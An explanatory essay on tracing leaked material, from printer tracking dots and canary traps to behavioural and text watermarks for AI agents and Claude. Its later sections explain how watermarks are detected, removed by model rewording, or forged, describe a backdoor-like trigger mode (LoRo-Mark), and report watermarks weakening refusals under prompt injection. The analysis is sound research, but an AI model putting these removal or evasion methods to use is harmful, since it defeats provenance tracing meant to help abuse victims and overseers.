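The serial number identifies a machine, but investigators still have to find its owner. Indymedia UK (2005), reposting one of the Dutch news reports, explains that the manufacturer can tell the police which country and dealer received a printer. The dealer can then name the shop that sold it. EFF adds that distributors typically kept databases of buyers.

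Ed Kraszewski, a spokesman for the Dutch national police, told reporters that tracing documents by their printer dots had "proven to be successful in the past", but he could not give details of any case. There seems to be no public count of convictions in the Netherlands, the United States or anywhere else, so outsiders can't tell whether police have solved thousands of cases this way or a handful.

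The marks did not stop people from forging money with copiers and printers. *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (National Academies, 1993) estimated that fakes made on office copiers were worth $1 million in 1990 and $6–8 million in 1992. A Secret Service spokesman quoted in the 2005 newspaper column *Privacy worries?* said that copiers and printers produced 56 per cent of counterfeit currency, up from 1 per cent ten years earlier.

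These figures don't prove that the dots were useless. Colour printers became far cheaper and more common over the same period, and counterfeiting might have grown even faster without the dots. But the dots could only deter counterfeiters who had heard of them, and most counterfeiters probably hadn't.

Xerox and the Secret Service said they used the dots only against counterfeiters. Crean told EFF that Xerox considered each Secret Service request separately and identified only machines suspected of printing currency. EFF replied that no law required them to keep to these limits, and warned that the government could find out who wrote anonymous political pamphlets, though its paper gave no example of this happening. The best-known case in which the dots supposedly exposed someone other than a counterfeiter came twelve years later.

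### Reality Winner

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor in Georgia, mailed a top-secret report on Russian hacking to The Intercept, a news website, which published it on 5 June. Readers soon noticed yellow dots on the published pages. Errata Security (2017), a security blog, used EFF's program to identify the printer and the time of printing, 6:20 on 9 May 2017. The blog pointed out that the NSA logs every print job, so it could have matched the dots to a person.

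Many people concluded that the dots had given Winner away. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), a university press release, says she was "reportedly identified and convicted" because of them. The FBI's account does not mention the dots. Garrick (2017), in *Criminal Complaint*, the affidavit that an FBI agent swore to obtain an arrest warrant, describes these steps:

1. On 30 May, the news outlet contacted the NSA about its planned story and gave it a copy of the report.
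2. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand.
3. The NSA's records showed that six people had printed it.
4. A search of those six people's work computers found that only Winner had been in email contact with the outlet.
5. On 3 June, Winner admitted to the FBI that she had printed the report, taken it out of her office and mailed it.

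The emails had nothing to do with the leak. Garrick (2017), in *Application for a Search Warrant*, says Winner appeared to ask the outlet for transcripts of a podcast in March, about five weeks before the report was written. But other evidence linked her to the leak. She had searched for the report on the NSA's classified system and printed it on 9 May, and it was the only intelligence report she printed that month. A reporter had also told another contractor that the envelope was postmarked Augusta, where Winner lived.

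Garrick wrote that he had included only enough to justify the warrants, so his silence about the dots does not prove that investigators ignored them. Emptywheel's *Which Was a More Sensitive Open Secret* treats it as certain that the FBI or NSA used the dots to confirm that they had the right person. This is plausible because the time and serial number could have narrowed six suspects to one. But the print logs and emails were enough to lead investigators to Winner. According to Vice, investigators would probably have checked who had printed or opened the file even without noticing the dots.

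The dots might have mattered more if the leaker had come from outside the NSA or had printed the report on a machine that kept no logs. They would have identified the printer, but investigators would have needed other evidence to find out who had used it.

### What happened after the dots became public

Manufacturers kept adding tracking dots after EFF exposed them, and no law required them to stop. Schneier's *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* reproduces the summary of a 2014 study, which found that no law or regulation required the marks or prevented manufacturers from letting customers opt out. Only some manufacturers acknowledged the marks in their documentation.

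Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether printer tracking dots were consistent with EU data protection and consumer law. Frattini (2008), in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, replied that he knew of no specific law on them. He wrote that the encoded information was not necessarily personal data, but that using it might violate the rights to privacy and data protection if it allowed someone to identify an individual. Frattini neither found a violation nor announced an investigation, although Out-Law News' *Commissioner says printers could break human rights law* makes his reply sound like a warning to manufacturers.

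EFF later obtained government documents suggesting that all major manufacturers of colour laser printers had secretly agreed to make printouts traceable, but it could not confirm this. In 2017, EFF stopped updating its list of printer models and warned that all recent colour laser printers probably added some kind of tracking code, perhaps without using yellow dots.

A year later, in the largest published study of the dots, *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, Richter, Escher and colleagues (2018) examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers from 18 manufacturers. They found four kinds of pattern, with 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits. One of the four was new, according to the study's abstract, although The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) says all four were. Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* reports that every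 pattern revealed the manufacturer and serial number, and some also gave the date and time.

The researchers found no dots on prints from Brother, Samsung or Tektronix machines. Printer buyers can't safely rely on this finding, because EFF lists two Brother models that did produce dots. EDRi explains that a few companies make the print engines used by many brands.

The study's free software, *Deda*, can read the dots and disguise them. It finds where a particular printer puts its dots and adds more at other positions in the grid, so that the code no longer makes sense. It can also create a new pattern or copy an existing one, so a page could appear to come from a printer that never produced it. When the researchers asked manufacturers about the dots, most declined to comment. One suggested asking the German central bank and an international group of central banks, but neither could explain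 the technology.

The dots still catch careless people. In 2025, collectors of Pokémon cards examined supposed prototypes from the mid-1990s that a grading company had certified as genuine. Many carried tracking dots that encoded a 2024 printing date, which the collectors could check themselves because the code was public. The company asked owners to return the cards so it could investigate. By then, the dots had been public knowledge for twenty years, and free software to disguise them had been available for six.

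### How a canary trap works

A canary trap identifies a person directly if only one person had access to each version. For example, a company director could choose ten places in a memo where either of two wordings would do, such as "start" or "begin", which allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, distinct copies. The director records which employee received which copy. If a newspaper prints the memo word for word, the director compares the ten places with the record and finds which employee received that copy.

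A leaker who summarises the memo removes the mark without having to find it. Two recipients can also defeat it by comparing their copies. On average, two randomly assigned copies differ in five of the ten places. A file comparison program will find these at once, but it cannot find the other five, where the copies agree.

The two recipients can then choose either wording in each of the five places, which gives them 32 possible versions to leak. Two of these are their own copies, and if the director has sent out all 1,024 versions, each of the other 30 points to an innocent colleague. If only 50 employees received the memo, most of the mixed versions match nobody's copy, so the director will probably realise that someone has combined two copies. But the director won't be able to tell who did it, since about 69 of the 1,225 possible pairs of employees could have produced the same mixture.

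### The cost of resisting collusion

In 2003, the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that can still identify at least one of the people who combined their copies. It relies on the places where their copies agree, which they cannot detect and therefore do not change. The code works as follows:

1. For each place in the document, the sender secretly chooses a probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1.
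2. Each recipient gets wording A in that place with probability *p*, and wording B otherwise.
3. When a copy leaks, the sender looks at every place where it has wording A. Recipients who also have A there gain √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points. Those who have B lose √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points.
4. The sender accuses anyone whose total passes a fixed threshold.

For example, if *p* is 0.1, a recipient who has A gains 3 points and one who has B loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient has A one time in ten, so their expected score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The colluders built the leaked copy from their own copies, so those match it more often than they would by chance. With enough places, at least one colluder will probably pass the threshold.

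The difficulty is that the code needs many places. To resist *c* colluders with a probability *ε* of accusing any particular innocent recipient, Tardos's code uses 100 × *c*² × ln(1/*ε*) places, with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. For two colluders and an *ε* of 1 in 1,000, the logarithm rounds up from 6.9 to 7, so the code needs 100 × 4 × 7 = 2,800 places. Ten colluders would require 70,000 places at the same *ε*.

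An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is also too high when there are many recipients, because with 1,000 the sender could accuse up to one innocent person on average. Lowering the rate to 1 in a million doubles the code to 5,600 places. Later researchers shortened the code several times over, but it is still much too long for a memo, and Tardos proved that its length must grow roughly with the square of the number of colluders.

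### Who the traps caught

Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in October 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker with a canary trap. He said the company sent employees seemingly identical emails with either one or two spaces between sentences, and the pattern of spaces identified the leaker, who had to leave. Retyping such an email destroys the mark, and web pages normally hide it by displaying two spaces as one.

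Press accounts say a similar trap at Tesla failed in about 2008. Musk had reportedly sent each employee a slightly different email about a new confidentiality agreement. The company's chief lawyer then forwarded his own copy to the staff, which gave everyone a version they could leak without being identified. It is unclear whether Musk's account of a successful trap refers to the same episode. If it does, the two accounts conflict, and his is the only evidence that the trap worked.

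Coleen Rooney, who is married to the footballer Wayne Rooney, suspected that a follower of her private Instagram account was selling stories about her to The Sun. To test this, she made up stories over several months in 2019, including one about a flooded basement, and let only one follower's account see them, rather than showing different versions to different followers. The Sun printed them, and in October Rooney announced that the account belonged to Rebekah Vardy, the wife of another footballer.

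Vardy sued for libel. Rooney's announcement had ended with the words "Rebekah Vardy's account", and Vardy's lawyers argued that this did not accuse her personally. In 2020, a judge decided that ordinary readers would think it did. Rooney therefore had to prove that Vardy was responsible. The false stories alone were not enough, because other people might have used the account.

In July 2022, the High Court in London dismissed Vardy's claim and found the accusation substantially true. The judge concluded that Vardy's agent had probably passed information to The Sun and that Vardy had known and taken part. WhatsApp messages between the two were important evidence. The trap had identified the right account, but establishing who was behind the leaks took nearly three years and a trial.

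Film studios have used the same idea on a larger scale. In 1982, Kodak and the American film industry's trade association developed a pattern of tiny dots that differed on each print of a film. When a pirated copy appeared, the studio could tell which print it came from and which cinemas had shown that print, but not who had recorded it. A later version by the company Deluxe used larger, reddish-brown dots that were easier to recover from a poor recording, but filmgoers noticed them and called them "crap code".

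Studios said they had used the codes to trace many illegal recordings to Canada, especially to cinemas in Montreal. In May 2007, Warner Bros. cancelled its preview screenings in the country. The next month, the Canadian parliament made it a crime to record a film in a cinema without permission. The marks therefore helped the studios change the law, even when they could not identify individual pirates.

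In late 2003, film studios announced that they would send individually coded videotapes to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, who vote on the Oscars. Members had to promise in writing not to pass them on. Within months, investigators traced pirated copies to the actor Carmine Caridi, who had been sending his tapes to an acquaintance in Illinois. The Academy expelled him, and a court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. $300,000. Caridi's case is evidence that marks can help identify the source of a leak even after their use has been announced.

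### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

Caridi and the Pokémon forgers were caught after the marks had become public knowledge, which suggests that a developer would not lose all its tracing power by announcing a mark. These cases do not show how many people removed or avoided the marks, since most of those people remain unknown. An organised distiller that tests a developer's defences is also less likely to be careless than a film fan or a forger of collectors' cards.

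Printer makers do not have an account for each user. Distributors may know who bought a machine, but it can change owners or be shared by a whole office. An AI developer can usually trace a customer more directly through its account records, sometimes without any mark, much as the NSA traced Winner through its print logs.

Canary traps are easier to justify than marks in an agent's work because they usually target people who have a duty of confidentiality. Tesla's employees and the Academy's members were not supposed to share what they received, and the marks did no harm to those who kept the material confidential. Most of an AI company's customers have no such duty and intend to share much of what an agent writes for them.

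Comparing copies is less of a threat to a mark in a model's text than to one in a memo. A model's answers normally vary, so two customers who ask the same question cannot tell which differences come from the mark. They could still splice their answers together, and a code that resists this would need a lot of text. Even at the best rate Park and colleagues reported, 32 bits in 200 tokens, the 2,800-bit code in Tardos's smallest example would take about 17,500 tokens.

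A developer is also unlikely to keep a mark in an agent's software secret for as long as Xerox did. The marker in Claude Code lasted about three months. Some of the thousands of programmers who use coding agents routinely take new versions apart, whereas few office workers examined blank paper under blue light.

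## Can an agent's actions carry an identifier?

A canary trap relies on wording that the sender can vary, but an agent's log contains little such wording. Agents mostly send other people's systems clicks, commands and tool calls (structured requests to another program, such as a flight search with two airports and a date). Researchers have therefore tried to hide identifiers in the agent's choice of what to do next.

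### Why text watermarks fade in an agent's log

A model may write dozens of tokens to express a single decision. In *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that a text watermark nudges each of these tokens separately, so it mostly changes how the model phrases the decision and has little effect on which tool the agent calls. Outsiders often can't see that phrasing. The paper cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 24 of which showed them only the agent's actions, not its reasoning.

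A developer could train a mark into the model itself, but many companies build agents on models that they rent and cannot retrain. These companies can instead add a behavioural watermark through the agent's harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its decisions.

### How AgentMark encodes an identifier

Huang and colleagues published AgentMark in January 2026. Suppose that a travel agent built on it has three sensible next steps. It could search for flights (probability 0.5), check the user's calendar (0.25) or ask about the budget (0.25). AgentMark then works as follows:

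1. The harness asks the model for a list of possible behaviours with a probability for each, instead of asking it for a decision.
2. The harness sorts the behaviours into groups whose members are equally likely. Here one group contains only "search", and the harness will use it 25 per cent of the time. The other contains all three behaviours, and the harness will use it 75 per cent of the time.
3. A random number generator picks one of the groups. Its seed combines the secret key with the context, which includes the step number, the agent's recent history and what it has just seen.
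4. If the group has only one member, the agent does that and the step carries no information. If it has three, the next bits of the identifier decide. The harness first scrambles them with the key so that they look random. A 0 selects one behaviour, 10 another and 11 the third, and the key determines which behaviour comes first in this order.
5. A reader who has the key, the context and the list of probabilities can repeat the grouping, see what the agent did and work out the bits.

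The agent still searches half the time, because 25 per cent plus a third of 75 per cent is 50 per cent. It chooses each of the other behaviours 25 per cent of the time, which is a third of 75 per cent.

A choice can carry more information when it is less predictable. A behaviour with probability 0.5 can encode one bit, and a behaviour with probability 0.25 can encode two. The limit in this example is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits per step on average. Twenty such steps can carry at most 30 bits on average, which is just enough to identify one user among a billion but leaves no bits for correcting errors.

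AgentMark falls somewhat short of this limit. In the example, a quarter of the steps carry nothing and the others average 1.5 bits, so the average over all steps is 1.125 bits and a 30-bit identifier takes about 27 steps. An agent needs far more steps when its choice is nearly certain. If one behaviour has a probability of 99 per cent and another 1 per cent, each step can carry only about 0.08 bits, and the identifier takes at least 370 steps.

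### Reading an identifier from an incomplete log

Logs often have gaps, so if the harness wrote the identifier one bit after another, a missing step could remove a bit for good. To avoid this, AgentMark uses the key to select a random set of the identifier's bits for each bit it embeds. The harness embeds a 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1s, and a 0 otherwise. Each embedded bit that survives gives the reader one equation. Any 30 independent equations are enough to solve for a 30-bit identifier, whichever steps they come from. With ten more equations than the minimum, the chance that the reader cannot find a unique answer is below one in a thousand.

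Extra equations also help identify unmarked logs, because an unmarked log's equations will probably contradict each other. Huang and colleagues simulated this with a 128-bit identifier. With no extra equations, 60.6 per cent of unmarked logs passed as marked. This fell to 0.4 per cent with eight extra equations, and to none in 1,000 trials with 14 or more. Adding eight bits to a 30-bit identifier would bring the travel agent's total to about 34 steps.

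The researchers' test on logs with missing steps was easier than tracing a user would be. The identifier had only eight bits, enough to distinguish 256 users, and they chose 25 long logs from which they could recover it perfectly before deleting any steps.

The larger difficulty is that whoever reads the mark needs the probabilities and the context for each step, and a victim such as Hugging Face would have neither. The developer could try to recreate them by reconstructing what the agent saw and showing it to the model. But when Huang and colleagues reworded the agent's observations without changing their meaning, only 16.8 per cent of the marked steps gave the same bits. In *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that the code for this test kept the key for each step fixed. In real use, the rewording would change that key too, so the result could be worse.

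The developer could also take the probabilities from its own records, but it would first have to know which session to look up, and finding that session is the identifier's purpose. It could try every session active at the time, but then it could also compare those sessions' actions with the victim's log directly, without any mark.

### How marking affects the agent's work

Agent Guide (2025), AgentMark's predecessor by several of the same researchers, changes the probabilities of an agent's behaviours. At each step, the key and the step number determine which behaviours the harness makes more likely. Counting these favoured behaviours, much as a text detector counts green words, shows only whether a mark is present.

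Huang and colleagues tested AgentMark against a version of this method that favoured half of the behaviours at each step. If two behaviours were equally likely, favouring one raised its probability from 50 to 88 per cent. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent finds and moves household objects, and ToolBench, in which it answers requests with the help of online services. The agents ran on the model DeepSeek-Chat and completed these shares of their tasks:

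| Tasks | No mark | AgentMark | Biased choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard tasks | 89.5% | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| ALFWorld, a different mix of tasks | 96.8% | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| ToolBench | 59.9% | 59.7% | 58.5% |

On the standard household tasks, the biased agents also needed more steps when they succeeded, averaging 26.1 instead of 19.7. The researchers attribute this to small distortions adding up over a long task. But the gap is large in only one of the three sets, so the evidence against biased choices is narrower than the researchers suggest. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, AgentMark lowered success on the standard household tasks from 70.6 to 67.8 per cent and left the other two sets about the same.

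A later test, reported in *LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to AgentMark. Agents attempted 100 tasks in each of three fields, and another AI model judged their answers. With AgentMark, the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62 to 56 per cent on data tasks, from 60 to 50 on business tasks and from 71 to 59 on social ones. Across all 300 tasks, it fell from 64 to 55 per cent, a drop probably too large to be chance. Zou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they also used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which may explain why their results differ from the earlier ones.

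AgentMark preserves only the probabilities that the model outputs when the harness prompts for them, and these may not match what the model would otherwise have done. Ji and colleagues obtained the probabilities both by prompting the model and by reading its internal scores for each option, and the two resulting measures of the agent's uncertainty at each step had a correlation of only 0.13. If a small model outputs poor probabilities, the harness will still choose according to them. Listing the options first may help a stronger model. DeepSeek-Chat completed only 83.1 per cent of the standard household tasks when it chose without doing so.

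Huang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentMark requires a fixed list of possible behaviours and detailed logs, and that it can carry little information when the agent is confident. It therefore suits a customer-service agent with twenty permitted actions better than a coding agent that can type any command.

### Marks that survive gaps and renamed tools

Agent Guide ties each favoured set to a step number, so one missing step misaligns the rest of the log. In SeqWM, which An and colleagues published in May 2026, the key and the agent's last three actions determine which actions the harness will favour next. A reader can therefore check each run of four consecutive actions separately, and a missing action spoils at most four of these runs.

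The reader scores the log with the true key and with 1,000 wrong ones. If the log were unmarked, the true key would score highest only about once in a thousand times. An and colleagues tried this with three small open-weight models on ToolBench, ALFWorld and a simulated Reddit. The true key outscored every wrong key in eight of the nine combinations of model and environment, and it outscored all but about nine wrong keys in the other.

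These results required a lot of data. A ToolBench task could take at most six steps, and the first three carried no mark, so each task had at most three marked steps. By the researchers' own formula, the score they predicted for ToolBench requires at least 386 marked steps, so they must have combined at least 129 tasks.

An and colleagues say that SeqWM preserves the agent's usefulness, but their experiments measure only detection, and one of their settings gives reason to doubt the claim. Before favouring any action, the harness raises every action's probability to at least 20 per cent. Suppose an agent gives the right action a probability of 94 per cent and three wrong ones 2 per cent each. After the harness raises the wrong ones and rescales the total to 100 per cent, the right action's probability is only 61 per cent. An agent that chose wrong actions this often would probably fail more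 tasks.

The researchers leave adaptive attackers and reworded actions to future work. They advise companies to "communicate clearly when such schemes are active", which would rule out using SeqWM as a covert mark.

AgentMark, Agent Guide and SeqWM all depend on exact action names. If someone changes "flight search" to "find flights" in the log, the reader can no longer match the action to the mark. Ji and colleagues addressed this in October 2026 by sorting 2,128 ToolBench tools into 100 clusters by meaning. Their method marks the agent's choice of cluster, and a renamed tool usually stays in the same one.

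They tested the method with five open-weight models. Each model ran 600 ToolBench tasks, which were grouped into 30 logs of 20 tasks. After another model had reworded the tools' names and descriptions, the method detected the mark in 49 to 66 per cent of the logs, depending on the model. A version that used exact names detected it in 5 to 17 per cent. The false-positive rate was about 1 per cent. On ALFWorld, the corresponding detection rate was 92 to 97 per cent, with a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent.

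Clustering makes the mark harder to detect even when nobody has renamed anything. On unaltered ToolBench logs, the method found the mark in 71 to 84 per cent of cases, while the exact-name version found it in all of them. The choice of cluster can also carry only about half as much information as the choice of tool. Ji and colleagues calculate that a 128-bit identifier would take at least 422 steps, and by the same formula a 30-bit one would take 99.

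The effect on the agent's work is uncertain here too. Marked agents made the same choice as unmarked ones 72 to 83 per cent of the time on ToolBench and 56 to 70 per cent on ALFWorld. A different choice is not necessarily worse, but the ToolBench agents received no results from the tools they called, so the test could not show whether they would have completed their tasks. Ji and colleagues also list as limitations the small size of their models and a form of forgery by copying that they could not prevent.

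### A mark that only the owner can trigger

LoRo-Mark, from September 2026, leaves ordinary work unmarked. Zou and colleagues designed it for a company that suspects a competitor of reselling its agent under another name. The company sends the suspected service a request that looks normal, such as a hotel booking, but uses values, such as the budget and the date, that contain a code computed with a secret key. The agent's harness checks every request for a valid code before passing it to the model. When it finds one, it switches to a mode in which the agent's actions encode a copyright message.

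In this mode the harness can choose actions without regard to the task, so each step can carry much more information, or six bits if there are 64 possible actions. The researchers used 52 steps to record three copies of a 104-bit message, in case somebody altered the log. After replacing a tenth of the actions, they could still recover the message 88 per cent of the time.

None of 10,000 ordinary requests triggered the special mode. As expected, the agent's scores on the 300 test tasks did not change, because the harness leaves ordinary requests alone. Accidental triggers are more likely when a request has little room for the code. With only 14 bits, about one request in 20,000 triggered the mode.

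LoRo-Mark would not have helped Hugging Face, because an agent that never receives the owner's request leaves no mark. It could help a developer investigate a reseller. The developer could buy access, send the secret request and have the agent's actions spell out the account number instead of a copyright message. But if the reseller forwarded the request unchanged, the developer could find the account more easily by searching its own logs for the text.

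Customers might also object to the secret mode. Zou and colleagues say they took inspiration from research on undetectable backdoors in AI models. The word "backdoor" fits LoRo-Mark better than the Claude Code marker, because with LoRo-Mark a message from outside can change what the agent does.

### From proving ownership to identifying users

Most of this research is meant to protect a company's property. An and colleagues describe agents and their training data as valuable assets that competitors can copy, and Ji and colleagues want owners to be able to prove that a log came from their agent. Huang and colleagues also mention impersonation and disinformation, but they too focus mainly on intellectual property. The owner in these papers usually has one suspect and asks a yes-or-no question. Tracing a user means picking one account out of millions, so the mark has to distinguish between accounts.

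SeqWM's test allows a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, which may be acceptable when a company checks one suspicious service, but errors matter far more when the aim is to identify one user among many. A developer could use SeqWM to identify users by giving each account its own key and testing a log against every key. With a million accounts, about 10,000 innocent ones would match. Comparing each key with 1,000 wrong ones cannot solve this, because the strongest possible result would still occur by chance in about one test in a thousand.

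Collecting enough data to identify a user is also harder. An owner can combine all the logs from a suspected service, since every task should carry the same mark, but an investigator can combine two logs only after establishing that they came from the same user. Long attacks are the most promising cases. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by one attacker, and even a tenth of a bit per action would add up to 1,700 bits. An agent that sends one threatening message or deletes one database leaves far too little data to identify its user.

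The developer must also control the harness, as it does when an agent runs entirely on the developer's servers. Claude Code runs on users' own computers, so if it placed the mark, users could extract the key from the program. Customers who rent only the model and write their own harness could leave the mark out.

Finally, if the method makes the agent slightly worse at its job, as Zou and colleagues found with AgentMark, more of the customers' tasks fail because of a mark that identifies them. A developer that kept the mark secret would also be hiding this drop in performance.

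No developer is publicly known to use a behavioural watermark in a product. Huang and colleagues mention only one watermark in commercial use, SynthID-Text, which marks words. A developer could be using a behavioural watermark secretly, but is unlikely to choose one for tracing users because the published methods are not yet good enough.

### How a text watermark can change an agent's actions

Text watermarks are already in products, and they may affect an agent's actions even when those actions carry no readable mark. An agent chooses which tool to call, and what values to pass to it, through the same word-by-word process that produces its prose.

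Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published on 17 September 2026, reports a test of SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, on six models. Lasso compared paired runs with and without the watermark to see whether agents called tools correctly and whether models refused harmful requests, including under prompt injection, an attack that slips malicious instructions into what the model reads. The watermark affected whether tool calls were correct and weakened some refusals under prompt injection. On some models, it changed more outcomes than adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

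Lasso compared pairs because averages can hide changes. If a watermark turns ten refusals into harmful answers and ten harmful answers into refusals, the refusal rate stays the same although 20 outcomes have changed. Lasso calls the share of changed outcomes "churn". Blanco (2026) reports in *Watermarking IA* that churn for Gemma-3-27b rose from 6.0 to 23.5 per cent under prompt injection, and compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points. If both figures come from the same test, the watermark turned about 18 per cent of outcomes from refusal to compliance and 5.5 per cent the other way.

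These effects are large but do not apply to every model. Lasso found that they depended on both the model and the watermark's key. Nová, in *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů*, rightly cautions that a watermarked model is not automatically less safe. Two runs of an unmarked model can also differ, so the watermark did not necessarily cause all of the churn. Lasso sells products that protect agents against prompt injection, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such risks.

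Developers and other researchers have reported no loss of quality from the same method. Google DeepMind (2024) said that SynthID marks text without compromising its "quality, accuracy, creativity or speed". *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested it on two smaller open-weight models, using 500 open-ended questions. For each question, the researchers compared a marked answer with an unmarked one, and two unmarked answers that differed only in their random starting point. The watermark changed the prose no more than a new starting point did. On programming tasks, Gemma-2-9B produced correct code 61.8 per cent of the time with the watermark and 61.4 per cent without it.

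Both sets of findings could be right. SynthID-Text leaves a model's probabilities unchanged on average over all possible keys, but a developer normally uses one key for a long time. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin an answer with "Sure" or "Sorry". In the simplest version of SynthID's tournament, with one scoring function and two sampled candidates, a key that gives "Sure" a 1 and "Sorry" a 0 raises the chance of "Sure" to 75 per cent, while a key with the opposite scores lowers it to 25 per cent. If the same few words come before this choice in many conversations, a single key will shift the probabilities in the same direction in all of them.

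Such a push hardly matters in an essay, where "Sure" might replace "Certainly", but it matters a great deal when the word determines whether an agent obeys an attacker. Finding that watermarked prose is as good as unmarked prose therefore does not show that a watermark is safe in an agent. Equal average scores on code also do not show how many individual programs changed from right to wrong.

Anthropic could check this for Claude by running the same tool tasks and attacks with the watermark on, using its real key, and again with it off. Outsiders cannot do this because users can't turn the watermark off.

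## Can the mark be detected, removed or forged?

Users can, however, try to find, remove or forge Claude's watermark, as they can with any hidden mark. If someone finds the mark, the developer loses the secrecy it was relying on. If an abuser removes it, the victim loses a way to trace the abuse. A forged mark harms the innocent person or company it points to.

### Finding a mark

A mark is easiest to find when software adds it on the user's own computer. The programmers who exposed the Claude Code marker read the program, so they learned both that the marker existed and what each apostrophe meant. When a developer adds the mark on its own servers, outsiders can study only the model's answers.

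In 2025, people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's answers, according to *Watermarks Without Verification*. OpenAI said they were a by-product of training, so an unusual character does not prove that a developer is marking text.

A watermark in the choice of words is much harder to find. Cryptographers call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key could tell marked text from ordinary text using any realistic amount of computing power. Han and Hashimoto (2026) point out in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* that someone with the key can still detect the mark.

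SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, offers a weaker guarantee. Because the key stays the same, repeated answers to one prompt are more alike than they would otherwise be, and someone who collects enough of them might notice.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports ten versions of a test published by other researchers, run in September 2026 on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked. The original test asks a model to copy a short sentence ending in a repeated digit, such as "I ate 3333", and then add a random choice from four fruits. A watermark biases that choice according to the last few tokens, so "3333" should make the same fruit more likely whatever words come before it, and another digit may make a different fruit more likely. None of the ten versions detected a watermark.

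Desyatirikov found one possible reason by experimenting on a small open-weight model. SynthID-Text skips the mark when the same few tokens have already appeared earlier in the answer. If a developer also counts tokens in the user's prompt, the sentence that the model copies counts as a repeat, so its choice of fruit carries no mark. With this change, the test gave the same result as for an unmarked model, although the watermark was still active elsewhere. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic made the same change.

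He then redesigned the test so that the model had to write something new. The prompt gave it a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits, and it had to write the number without the spaces before choosing a fruit. When only the last digit changed, the share of answers in which Fable picked the fruit it chose most often varied by 57 percentage points. The range was only 7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic listed as watermarked at the time.

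The result was inconclusive under the rules he had set beforehand, because Fable had refused 44 per cent of the requests and had refused more often for some digits than for others. An unmarked open-weight model also varied by 59 points on the same test.

By November, Anthropic had added its watermark to the two comparison models, which let Desyatirikov gather better evidence by repeating the test with identical prompts. Sonnet 5's range rose from 12 to 47 points, and the digits that favoured each fruit were largely the same as for Fable. Neither model refused any requests this time. Two newer marked models showed a similar pattern, but Haiku 4.5 still showed nothing. Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm that the answers carry its mark.

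Anyone who had kept a model's earlier answers to suitable prompts could therefore expose a developer that secretly switched on a watermark. The September comparison took about 13,000 answers, which would be easy to collect for the distillers who gathered millions of exchanges with Claude. But this method can show only that a model probably has a watermark, not whether a particular text is marked or what information the mark carries.

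An outside test may be able to show whether a developer gives each customer a separate key, although *Watermarks Without Verification* argues that none could. If the pattern Desyatirikov found does come from the watermark, two customers could run his test and compare results, and different patterns would suggest different keys. The comparison would still miss a developer that used separate keys for only a few suspected accounts.

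An outsider could also check individual texts without the key if the developer helped. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes that a trusted auditor collect marked and unmarked samples from the developer and judge which group a disputed text resembles more. The developer could do this without revealing how its mark works, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to label the samples honestly.

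### Removing a mark

Some marked text can't be detected even before anyone edits it. *Watermarks Without Verification* tested SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unmarked texts. The detector found the mark in 39 per cent of 200-token passages and in 56 to 59 per cent of 400-token ones. On code it did little better than guessing. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Anthropic may use stronger settings or a better detector, but it has not published its detection rates.

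Rewording removes much of what is left. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five removal methods on six text watermarks. When the result also had to be well written, the most successful method on average was to have another language model rewrite the passage, which needs neither the key nor access to the detector. For a watermark that favours "green" words, rewriting removed 67 to 88 per cent of the marks the detector had found, depending on the model that wrote the text. Between 57 and 78 per cent of all passages lost their mark and still passed an automatic quality check.

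Other watermarks last longer. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested three marks that a model adds by following instructions in its prompt. Before any edits, the chance that a marked text would score higher than an unmarked one was at least 0.99 for all three marks (0.5 is no better than a coin toss).

| Edit | Chance that the marked text scores higher |
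|---|---|
| Translation into French and back | 0.93–0.98 |
| Three rounds of paraphrasing | 0.80–0.87 |
| Summarising, then expanding again | 0.60–0.89 |

*Watermarks Without Verification*, by contrast, concludes from earlier studies that marks like Claude's do not survive translation. The two findings concern different kinds of watermark, and an extortionist who has a letter translated might not translate it back.

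Anthropic accepts most of this. It expects some of Claude's watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, though it adds that it is debatable whether a fully rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is a fair answer if the aim is to label AI writing, but it doesn't help someone who receives a threatening letter that a second model has reworded. Anthropic's help page says a mark may also be missing because the text is short, has been translated or has been mixed with other writing, or because one of the six older models was used with non-default sampling settings.

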